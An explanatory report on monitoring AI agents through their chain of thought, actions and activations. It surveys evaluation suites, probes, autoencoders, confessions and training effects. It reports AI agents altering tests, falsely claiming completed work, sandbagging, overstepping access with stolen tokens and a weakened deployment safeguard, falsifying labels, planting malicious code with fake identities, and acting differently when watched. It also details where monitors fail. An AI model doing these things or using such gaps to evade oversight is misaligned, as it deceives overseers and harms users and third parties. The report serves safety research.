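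Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, must travel to cover 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each using particular results from relativity. An agent that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor looks for signs of all three.

In outcome-property evaluations, the result itself shows what the agent did. These evaluations include the impossible coding tasks and Flaky-tools, a set in which the agent can't finish because its tools fail or it lacks vital information. The monitor has to notice when the agent pretends to have finished.

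The suite's score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (recall) times the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases left unflagged).

Suppose a monitor reads only an agent's reasoning. It catches 80% of the runs in which the agent altered a test and correctly passes 95% of the innocent runs, so its score, the product of the two rates, is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the agent then stops writing any reasoning in half of the runs in which it alters a test, the monitor catches only 40% of them and its score falls to 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. The people who run the monitor would notice only that it raises fewer flags, which could also mean that the agent's behaviour had improved.

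More familiar measures would be misleading because models misbehave at different rates. The F1 score, for instance, combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of guilty runs and 99% of innocent ones has an F1 score of 0.99 if both kinds are equally common, but 0.66 if only 1% of runs are guilty. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

Intervention evaluations can overstate a monitor's recall. In the researchers' example, a model guessing among four options picks any given one 25% of the time. When a hint points to one option, the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The researchers can observe only the rise of 60 percentage points. They therefore count the monitor's recall as perfect if it flags 60/85, or 71%, of the runs with the hinted answer, although the hint decided 80/85,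 or 94%, of them. The model could leave the hint out of its reasoning in a quarter of the runs that the hint decided without lowering the monitor's score. The researchers recommend tasks in which the model would rarely give the hinted answer by chance, which narrows this gap.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

When Guan and colleagues ran the same models at different effort settings, monitorability tended to rise with the length of the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. One weak spot was Scruples, a set of tests in which the model judges who was in the wrong in a real-life dispute and may side with the user to please them. Monitors rarely found signs of this in the reasoning.

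In a training experiment, researchers rewarded a small model for writing reasoning that would not help anyone predict its actions. The model's monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote far less.

Developers can use this relationship by choosing a smaller model and letting it think for longer. It can match a larger model at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power and gives up a little capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The evidence comes from a single training run for each model size, and capability was measured only in mathematics, science and coding.

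### Problems with the suite

The suite's developers, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), traced an apparent drop in monitorability late in a model's training to statistical noise in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging in the test, but with only 30 runs of each version of a question, some questions seemed to show an effect by chance. The monitor then lost marks for missing an influence that wasn't there. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs to select questions with a clear effect and score the monitor on the other 12. Under this rule, too few questions remained late in training to report a score.

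Outside researchers who used the released evaluations found that such filtering leaves few questions. When they gave hints to three small DeepSeek models, the hints had a clear enough effect on only 3 to 5% of the questions from one mathematics set and 16 to 17% of those from a science set. The remaining questions also differ between models, so two models' scores on the same benchmark may come from different questions.

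They found a more basic fault, which is that some of the supposedly impossible coding tasks can be solved. OpenAI created these tasks by taking a known solution and requiring a much shorter or faster one. In one case the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. In one variant with strict time limits, the model passed all the tests in 14 of 125 runs, and all 14 solutions were genuine. Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that the model cheated, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating can be marked wrong. On the tasks with length limits, counting only clear cases of cheating raised the monitorability score by about 17 percentage points.

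Other limits were too strict. When a task set a 20-character limit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash argued that it must be a typo and raised it to 2,000. Whether that was cheating depends on what the instructions permitted.

These problems mainly weaken comparisons between models. Monitors that read different parts of the same runs are all tested on the same faulty tasks and labels, so the finding that reasoning text helps a monitor is more secure than any ranking of models. The outside researchers also point out that only outcome-property evaluations deal with harmful behaviour. The other two groups of evaluations test whether a model mentions what influenced it or spells out its steps.

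### Monitors that read only the reasoning

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought has nothing to evaluate when a model makes a tool call without writing any reasoning. When there is reasoning to read, the monitor can do very well. In OpenAI's honeypot test of GPT-6 Astra, it caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when the prompt did.

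Some lies need so little thought that they leave no trace in an agent's written reasoning. In Guan and colleagues' outcome-property evaluations, recall was fairly high except in Flaky-tools, where an agent only has to claim that it did the work. A monitor that sees the rest of the trajectory can still catch such a lie, because the trajectory contains failed tool calls followed by a report of success, but a CoT-only monitor sees neither the calls nor the report.

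Missing actions can also cause confusion in the other direction. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether Astra asks for confirmation before certain steps. The monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed because Astra was relying on the user's approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't read.

Developers can easily misreport the results of this kind of monitoring. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 300 of them without reasoning text, and a monitor flags 7 of the other 700. The flag rate is 1% of the runs the monitor could assess. A developer who reports 7 flags in 1,000 runs counts the 300 unassessed runs as clean, so an agent that writes less reasoning will look better.

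### Monitors that read only the actions

An action-only monitor loses nothing when the reasoning is missing, so its performance shows what remains for other monitors to use.

In January 2026, METR measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps monitors detect a hidden second task. When GPT-5 completed the hidden task, monitors caught it 80% of the time on average with access to its reasoning and 52% without. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 78% and 72%. METR set the monitors to flag 5% of innocent runs, so the GPT-5 results correspond to g-mean² scores of 0.76 and 0.49. These figures come from a July 2026 correction, which reduced the reported gain for GPT-5 from 58 percentage points to 28.

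Claude's smaller gain has at least two possible explanations. The monitors received only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and they often caught Claude even without the summaries. METR used only six main tasks and nine hidden ones, and the averages include some weak, older monitors.

Astra was easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor through its actions, but OpenAI found that only part of the difference was a real improvement. In two evaluations, Astra's final answers disclosed more of what had influenced them. In others, the difference came from monitors misjudging Sol, and in one adversarial test Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing what it had done. Monitoring Astra's actions is therefore unlikely to make up for what its reasoning leaves out.

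Action-only monitoring is also getting harder. In AISI's tests with simulated sandboxes, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网.

### Harm that leaves no telltale action

OpenAI expects an action-only monitor to catch many kinds of severe misbehaviour, because highly destructive actions are incriminating on their own. Many less destructive actions are too. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another run, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code, so Astra changed the deployment script to permit an exception. A reviewer doesn't need to know Astra's reasons to see that nobody had authorized either step.

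Sandbagging is different because the harmful act looks like an ordinary wrong answer. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, the first layer of its production monitoring system received the full record but caught almost none of the deliberate errors by Astra or Sol on questions about dangerous knowledge, even when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. On software tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate errors.

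Missing text doesn't explain all of these failures. A CoT-only monitor built to detect sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases on the knowledge questions, so the general monitor had missed evidence in the CoT. The sandbagging monitor did much worse with Astra when Astra had instructions to avoid detection.

Hidden motives can also be impossible to detect in a single run. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Each false label looks like a slip. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have had false labels, but none did. This suggests that the earlier false labels were not all slips, although the warning might have made Astra more careful as well as more honest. A monitor watching one run can't make this comparison.

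The invoice edit falls between these extremes because the change is visible but the reason for it isn't. Flagging the edit is useful whether it was a mistake or deliberate, since AISI lists mistakes among the things monitoring should detect. But the response should depend on the reason, because a developer can correct a misunderstanding with clearer instructions, while an agent that knowingly hides faults may do so again elsewhere.

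### Monitors that read everything

OpenAI uses full-context monitors for Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. When the agent writes nothing, a full-context monitor has the same evidence as an action-only one. In the honeypot test, full-context monitoring still caught every successful attack, including those that consisted only of tool calls. In separate sabotage tests where Astra was told to stay hidden, a sensitive full-context monitor missed very few cases.

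Across the whole suite, full-context monitors still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, so Astra's more revealing actions did not make up for its less revealing reasoning.

Giving a monitor more text to read can also mislead it. Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which an agent's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed to be aimed at the model that grades the agent's work. In a run without reasoning, the final response may be the only explanation a monitor receives, and the agent can write it to make itself look good.

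Developers could try to compensate for the missing reasoning by giving the monitor more time to think. OpenAI found that this helps, but that the benefit grows more slowly when the monitor can't read the model's reasoning.

### Summaries that never arrive

OpenAI's system card reports that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. This is a problem for anyone who monitors an agent from outside the company. AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cybersecurity tests.

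At that rate, a plan that the agent mentions in only one step has a 20% chance of appearing in a summary. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of incriminating summaries, they have a 16% chance of catching the plan. If the agent mentions the plan in five steps and each summary goes missing independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five summaries arrives. Missing summaries therefore reduce detection most for short choices, which are also the ones an agent is least likely to write about.

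These gaps don't affect OpenAI's own monitors. Better delivery of summaries would fix the problem for everyone else without changing the model, but it wouldn't help with choices the model never put into words.

### Investigating after an incident

Investigators can usually tell from logs what an agent did, but it is harder to establish why. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from the institute's cybersecurity tests. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

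AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering this. It then searched all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary network monitoring had raised the alarm and the maintainer had already rejected the code, so nobody needed the agent's reasoning to recognize an attack. Professor Chris Potts has made a similar argument about a case in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks monitoring the agents' reasoning would have added only imprecise and redundant signals to infrastructure monitoring.

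Detection still came late, since the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. On 23 October, almost three months after stopping the tests, AISI published a further examination of why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

Reasoning text can sometimes show whether a model misunderstood what it was allowed to do. In later AISI simulations, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked the user for permission before going beyond the task, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these runs, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. An investigator with only the action log would see a request, a reply and an action, which looks like an honest misunderstanding.

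Anthropic investigated several other cybersecurity incidents involving its models and identified biased reasoning as one of two recurring problems, a diagnosis that a list of commands wouldn't support. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. Such material can show whether a model behaves the same way elsewhere, which partly makes up for the missing explanation when a model gives none during a run.

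### Clean reasoning as evidence in an audit

Before a model is released, developers and outside testers audit it by placing it in situations that might bring out misbehaviour. If it behaves well and they find no ulterior motive in its reasoning, they may take this as evidence of good intent. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a model with bad intentions would be to reveal them.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden motive, and that an honest model's reasoning looks clean in 98% of audits. If a model with a hidden motive would produce clean reasoning only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 2%. If it would do so 90% of the time, because it rarely writes about its motive, the same result lowers the suspicion only to about 9%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

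Some audits look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its output. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging AI safety research when the sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI compared Mythos Preview's reasoning with its output and found that the model frequently tried to disguise the sabotage. This comparison finds no contradiction when a model continues the sabotage without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the count of disguised cases is a minimum.

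Auditors also use reasoning to discount good behaviour. OpenAI has a monitor read Astra's reasoning for signs that it behaved well only because it had noticed the test. This check misses any suspicion that Astra doesn't write down. OpenAI tracks this reasoning during training because it may not stay legible in the text. 凤凰网 reports that AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

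Training can make harmless-looking reasoning less informative. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. If training penalizes a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may drop the intention or just stop writing about it, and an auditor can't tell which from the text. Redwood Research says the error significantly reduces its confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. The error doesn't show that Mythos Preview learned to hide anything.

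Rising chain-of-thought controllability adds to the problem. In AISI's test of controllability, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI therefore wants auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, such as activation monitoring.

### How each scheme fares without reasoning text

| Scheme | What it relies on | Result when the reasoning is absent |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only monitoring | Plans and reasons in the text | Fails, because there is nothing to read |
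| Action-only monitoring | Tool calls, results and final message | Holds for openly harmful actions; remains weak on sandbagging and hidden motives |
| Full-context monitoring | Reasoning and actions together | Degrades to action-only monitoring |
| Review of summaries | The provider's account of the reasoning | Fails, whether the model wrote nothing or the provider sent nothing |
| Incident investigation | Logs for what happened, reasoning for why | Degrades: investigators can reconstruct the actions but often not the motive |
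| Audits that treat clean reasoning as good intent | The absence of suspicious text | Fails, because silence looks the same as innocence |

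## Recovering unspoken decisions from activations, questions and training

When an agent edits the invoice test without writing anything first, its activations may still contain its reason. Developers can try to read the reason from the activations, ask the agent for it, or train models to write their reasons down more often.

### Probes as monitors

Linear probes, which have shown that models often lean towards a tool call before they write anything, can also monitor an agent while it works. Developers start with runs where they know what the agent did, such as 500 where it hid a fault and 500 where it made an honest change. They record the activations at each edit and train the probe to score the fault-hiding runs higher than the honest ones. Then they use new honest runs to choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest edits exceed.

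A probe takes almost no extra compute because it only multiplies and adds numbers that the model has already computed, so it can check every tool call, including those made without any written reasoning. But a 1% false positive rate means about two false alarms in a task with 200 innocent calls, so a probe is more useful as a first filter than as grounds for stopping the agent. Taylor and colleagues reported in May 2026 that developers were starting to use linear probes for some purposes in production.

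Labelled examples are harder to get because someone has to know which training runs contain the hidden decision, and they can't learn this from the reasoning text if the decision never appeared there. Researchers can instead label examples by changing one thing in the prompt and recording whether the model's answer changes.

### Probes against text monitors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used this method to test what monitors lose when a model reasons in activations instead of text. It compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One version answers directly and another writes out its steps. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in continuous latent steps before they write an answer. CODI learns to do this by imitating its own written reasoning. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each latent step back into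 the matching written step.

The researchers gave these models maths word problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with and without a hint in which the user suggested an answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it switched to the hinted answer.

Unlike most hint experiments, this one used only correct hints. A model that gives a wrong hinted answer has almost certainly copied it, so a monitor could detect the hint's influence from the answer alone. With a correct hint, the model might have reached the answer by itself, so the monitor has to work out whether the hint made a difference.

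At first the latent models didn't follow hints in maths. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user suggested the right answer. The researchers therefore trained all four models to exploit hints. Afterwards each model got more than 93% of the questions right with a hint and did about as well as before without one.

Some monitors were language models that read text, and the others were probes that read activations. The table gives their average AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The text monitors in the table were trained for this task.

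| What the monitor reads | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answer, from the model that writes | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CODI's answer and its latent steps, turned into words | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CODI's activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In maths, the written steps help the monitor because a model that copies the hint usually gives an answer that contradicts them. One problem asks how long John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. If the model's working ends at 50 days but it answers 60, as the user suggested, the monitor can infer that the answer didn't come from the working. The final answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others.

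Everyday questions rarely leave such a trace, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 7% of the others. To check whether the lack of a trace explained the monitor's weak result, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with text from a random question. This forced a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

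The same difference explains why putting latent steps into words closed the gap in maths but not in question answering. The researchers translated the steps with the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens. In maths, it often produced numbers from the calculation, so the monitor could again find a contradiction. On everyday questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder, designed for such translation, did not improve the scores in either task, and on everyday questions it turned every latent step into the same empty phrase beginning with "People". Better translation might not have helped much, since even a monitor that read ordinary written reasoning scored only 0.68.

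The probes did well on both tasks but scored lower when the questions came from a different dataset. In maths, CODI's score fell from 0.90 to 0.87. On everyday questions, CODI's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's fell to 0.53, close to guessing. A rule that flagged every answer matching the hint scored 0.63 there.

An agent's choice to alter a test is more like the everyday questions than the maths, because many arguments could support it and few would contradict it. On the everyday questions, activations added the most information beyond the text, but probes also transferred worst to new material. The experiment covers one very small model that was deliberately trained to rely on hints, so the exact scores are weak evidence about frontier agents.

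### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, so investigators who don't know why an agent acted need a more open-ended method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, built at Anthropic. Each autoencoder consists of two language models. The first writes a short description of an activation from the model under study, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

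As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. They treat it as good if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

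In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Its text gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader. These descriptions include a motive, which goes beyond recovering a number or a city that the model didn't write down.

A second experiment tested whether such descriptions relate to what the model does. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often,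 while random changes had less effect. The unmentioned reward was therefore influencing the answer, although small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour considerably.

The descriptions can be wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the input text, since there is no equivalent check for claims about what the model was thinking. The describing model is also a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

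Even an accurate description can mislead an investigator. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the answer, not before it. A separate analysis showed that the model had already computed 491 and relied on its own result more than on the tool's. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

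The method also takes a lot of compute. Applying it to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half of training on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting the initial stage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trajectory would produce 5 million tokens of text, and in practice investigators have to sample. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per response and found less suspicion of being tested in the descriptions than the model had openly written. For an agent, it would make sense to read the activations just before its few consequential tool calls.

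### Questions to the activations

Investigators with a specific suspicion can test it with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt described a way to train one in *LatentQA* (2026). They give a model an instruction, such as to discuss quantum mechanics in its next reply, and record its activations. They then train the oracle to answer questions about that reply, using answers that follow from the instruction. Investigators could ask an oracle whether the invoice agent believed that 107.49 was correct.

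But the oracle can guess its answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. An open-ended description can also be false, but one that mentions the release deadline without a question prompting it is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about it.

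### Asking the agent afterwards

People outside the company that runs a model usually can't read its activations, but they can ask it questions. Guan and colleagues questioned agents that had finished their tasks, then gave the monitor the reasoning the agents wrote while answering. This substantially improved monitorability in many of their test environments, though they call the result preliminary.

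In the invoice example, the harness could prompt the agent with "Why did you change the expected total?" Each question requires one more response. If the agent's reasoning includes "the program was wrong, but the release was due", the monitor now has the missing admission, even if the agent gives the user a more flattering answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the agent may not answer honestly, and that it may work out a reason only when asked. It answers with the whole trajectory in its prompt, so it can notice connections that played no part in the original choice. A sincere answer may therefore be the agent's guess about its own behaviour.

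Developers can test whether an agent is guessing at its reasons by using a factor whose effect they know. In the earlier invented example, mentioning the release raised the number of test edits from 40 to 70 in 100 runs, so it accounts for about 30 of the 70. If the agent cites the release in all 70, it is probably picking the most likely reason from the prompt. If it never cites the release, the question has failed to reveal the influence. Citing it in about 30 would be encouraging, though developers still wouldn't know whether those were the runs the release had changed.

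### Requiring a reason before the call

Questioning a model after it acts can't undo a deletion, so a harness could instead refuse any consequential tool call that arrives without a stated reason. Its developers would list the calls that need a reason, such as deleting data, changing permissions or editing tests, and add a field for it to those tools. A blocking monitor would then compare the reason with the trajectory before the call runs. If only four of an agent's 200 calls are on the list, the agent would write very little extra text.

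The reason should come first in the tool call. A model writes its tokens in order, so a reason written after the file name and the new contents can't have influenced either. Putting the reason first at least gives the model a chance to change the edit. For example, it might write "I am changing the expected total because" and have no good way to finish the sentence.

The model may, however, invent a reason. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed a model into unnecessary tool calls, it usually made up facts to justify them. A model can also mislead whoever checks its work by stating that it complied, as the "No_macro_used" line shows.

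The requirement is more useful if the reason has to refer to something the monitor can check. The monitor can test "the tax table in rates.csv gives 107.49" by opening the file, whereas "the expected total was out of date" doesn't point to any evidence. An agent hiding the fault must then make a false claim that others can test instead of just leaving the fault out, which makes detection easier both before the edit and in a later investigation.

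The rule still won't reveal every omitted factor. The tax table may support 107.49 even if the agent looked for that support only because of the release. The rule therefore works better against false justifications than selective ones. Nobody seems to have published a trial of it with frontier agents, so this assessment is based on related experiments.

### More text from a smaller model

Developers can also make unexplained decisions less common by running a smaller model at a higher effort setting, a trade-off known as the "monitorability tax." Because effort is set at deployment, a company that has both the larger and smaller models can switch without further training.

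Suppose a large model solves a task with 500 tokens of reasoning and a smaller one needs 4,000 to do equally well. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token, its reasoning is still 60% more expensive, and the user waits longer. In return, the monitor has eight times as much text to read. The smaller model is also less likely to have chosen its answer before it began writing, since Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict larger models' answers earlier.

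This helps most with difficult work, where the smaller model has to write out steps that the larger one could do in its activations. Overwriting a number in a test file is easy for both models, so a higher effort setting may produce pages about the rounding error without mentioning the edit, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks without reasoning text at its highest settings suggest.

### Training models to reveal more

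Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to destroy monitorability, but it doesn't protect it. Guan and colleagues found no material decrease in monitorability at the scale of frontier training in late 2025. OpenAI later linked reinforcement learning to a rise in CoT controllability. The two findings are compatible, since a model may gain that ability without using it in the tests.

Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning text for how much it helps a reader predict the model's output. For example, "I'll change the expected total to 107.49" would score higher than a long discussion of the history of rounding. The method needs no labelled examples or monitor.

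The researchers tested this training method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One model's reasoning text had been compressed, another model had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier for both text monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

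But a text can predict an action perfectly without explaining it. The sentence about changing the expected total doesn't reveal that the release influenced the agent, or whether the agent knew the program was wrong. Informative text can also be unreadable, because a private code can carry as much information as plain English. The reward is therefore better suited to silent actions and irrelevant text than to omitted motives. Training can also target omitted influences. Jia and colleagues got a model to mention hints more often by making four changes to their method.

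OpenAI proposed another approach, confessions, in December 2025. After finishing its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

Keeping the rewards separate gives the agent a reason to report honestly. Suppose the invoice agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and 1 point for an honest report. If it alters the test, it gets 2 points in total if it admits this and 1 if it denies it. If it lost the point for the tests by admitting the change, it would get 1 point either way and would have no reason to be honest. The scheme requires a grader that can tell honest reports from dishonest ones during training, because a grader that accepts a false denial rewards the lie.

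A confession can also include only what the model is able to report. Jordan Taylor, lead author of AISI's May report, notes that harmful behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. If the remark about the release influenced the agent's choice without the agent being able to tell, an honest report would omit that influence.

### Why rewarding clean text teaches concealment

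Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless has nearly the opposite effect, though the idea may seem similar. Suppose the invoice agent gains 1 point in training when the tests pass and loses 1 point when a monitor finds an admission of cheating in its reasoning. An honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
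|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alters the test and admits it | 1 | 0 |
| Alters the test without admitting it | 1 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Without the penalty, the agent learns to cheat but gains nothing by hiding it, whereas adding the penalty makes silent cheating earn the most. If the developers instead checked the test file and withheld the point whenever the agent had changed it, both kinds of cheating would earn nothing and the honest repair would earn the most.

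Such a penalty removes the advantage that Korbak and colleagues saw in reasoning text, which is that training doesn't usually grade it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommends that, all else being equal, companies not train reasoning to "look nice". Guan and colleagues point out that developers can also put training pressure on reasoning by accident or indirectly.

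The same problem can affect the other remedies. If developers reward an agent whenever a monitor accepts its stated reason, the agent will learn which reasons the monitor accepts. Models can also learn to produce activations that a probe misclassifies. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent reasoning would still reveal a reliance on hints after reinforcement learning, and which probes would remain reliable. Developers who use one probe in training would need others kept out of training to check whether the behaviour itself has changed.

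### Whether these methods can replace readable reasoning

In December 2026, AISI judged that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI adds in its technical primer that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The institute had given more detailed reasons in May, after interviewing 25 experts. Taylor and colleagues called methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes were the most mature. Developers used the more advanced techniques experimentally in audits, but those techniques were not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

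Most training-based approaches, including confessions, were at an early stage. Many of the experts thought these approaches could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight as models come to need written reasoning less. The experts disagreed about whether the results would carry over to real use. A model that recognizes when it is being trained might learn to be candid only then.
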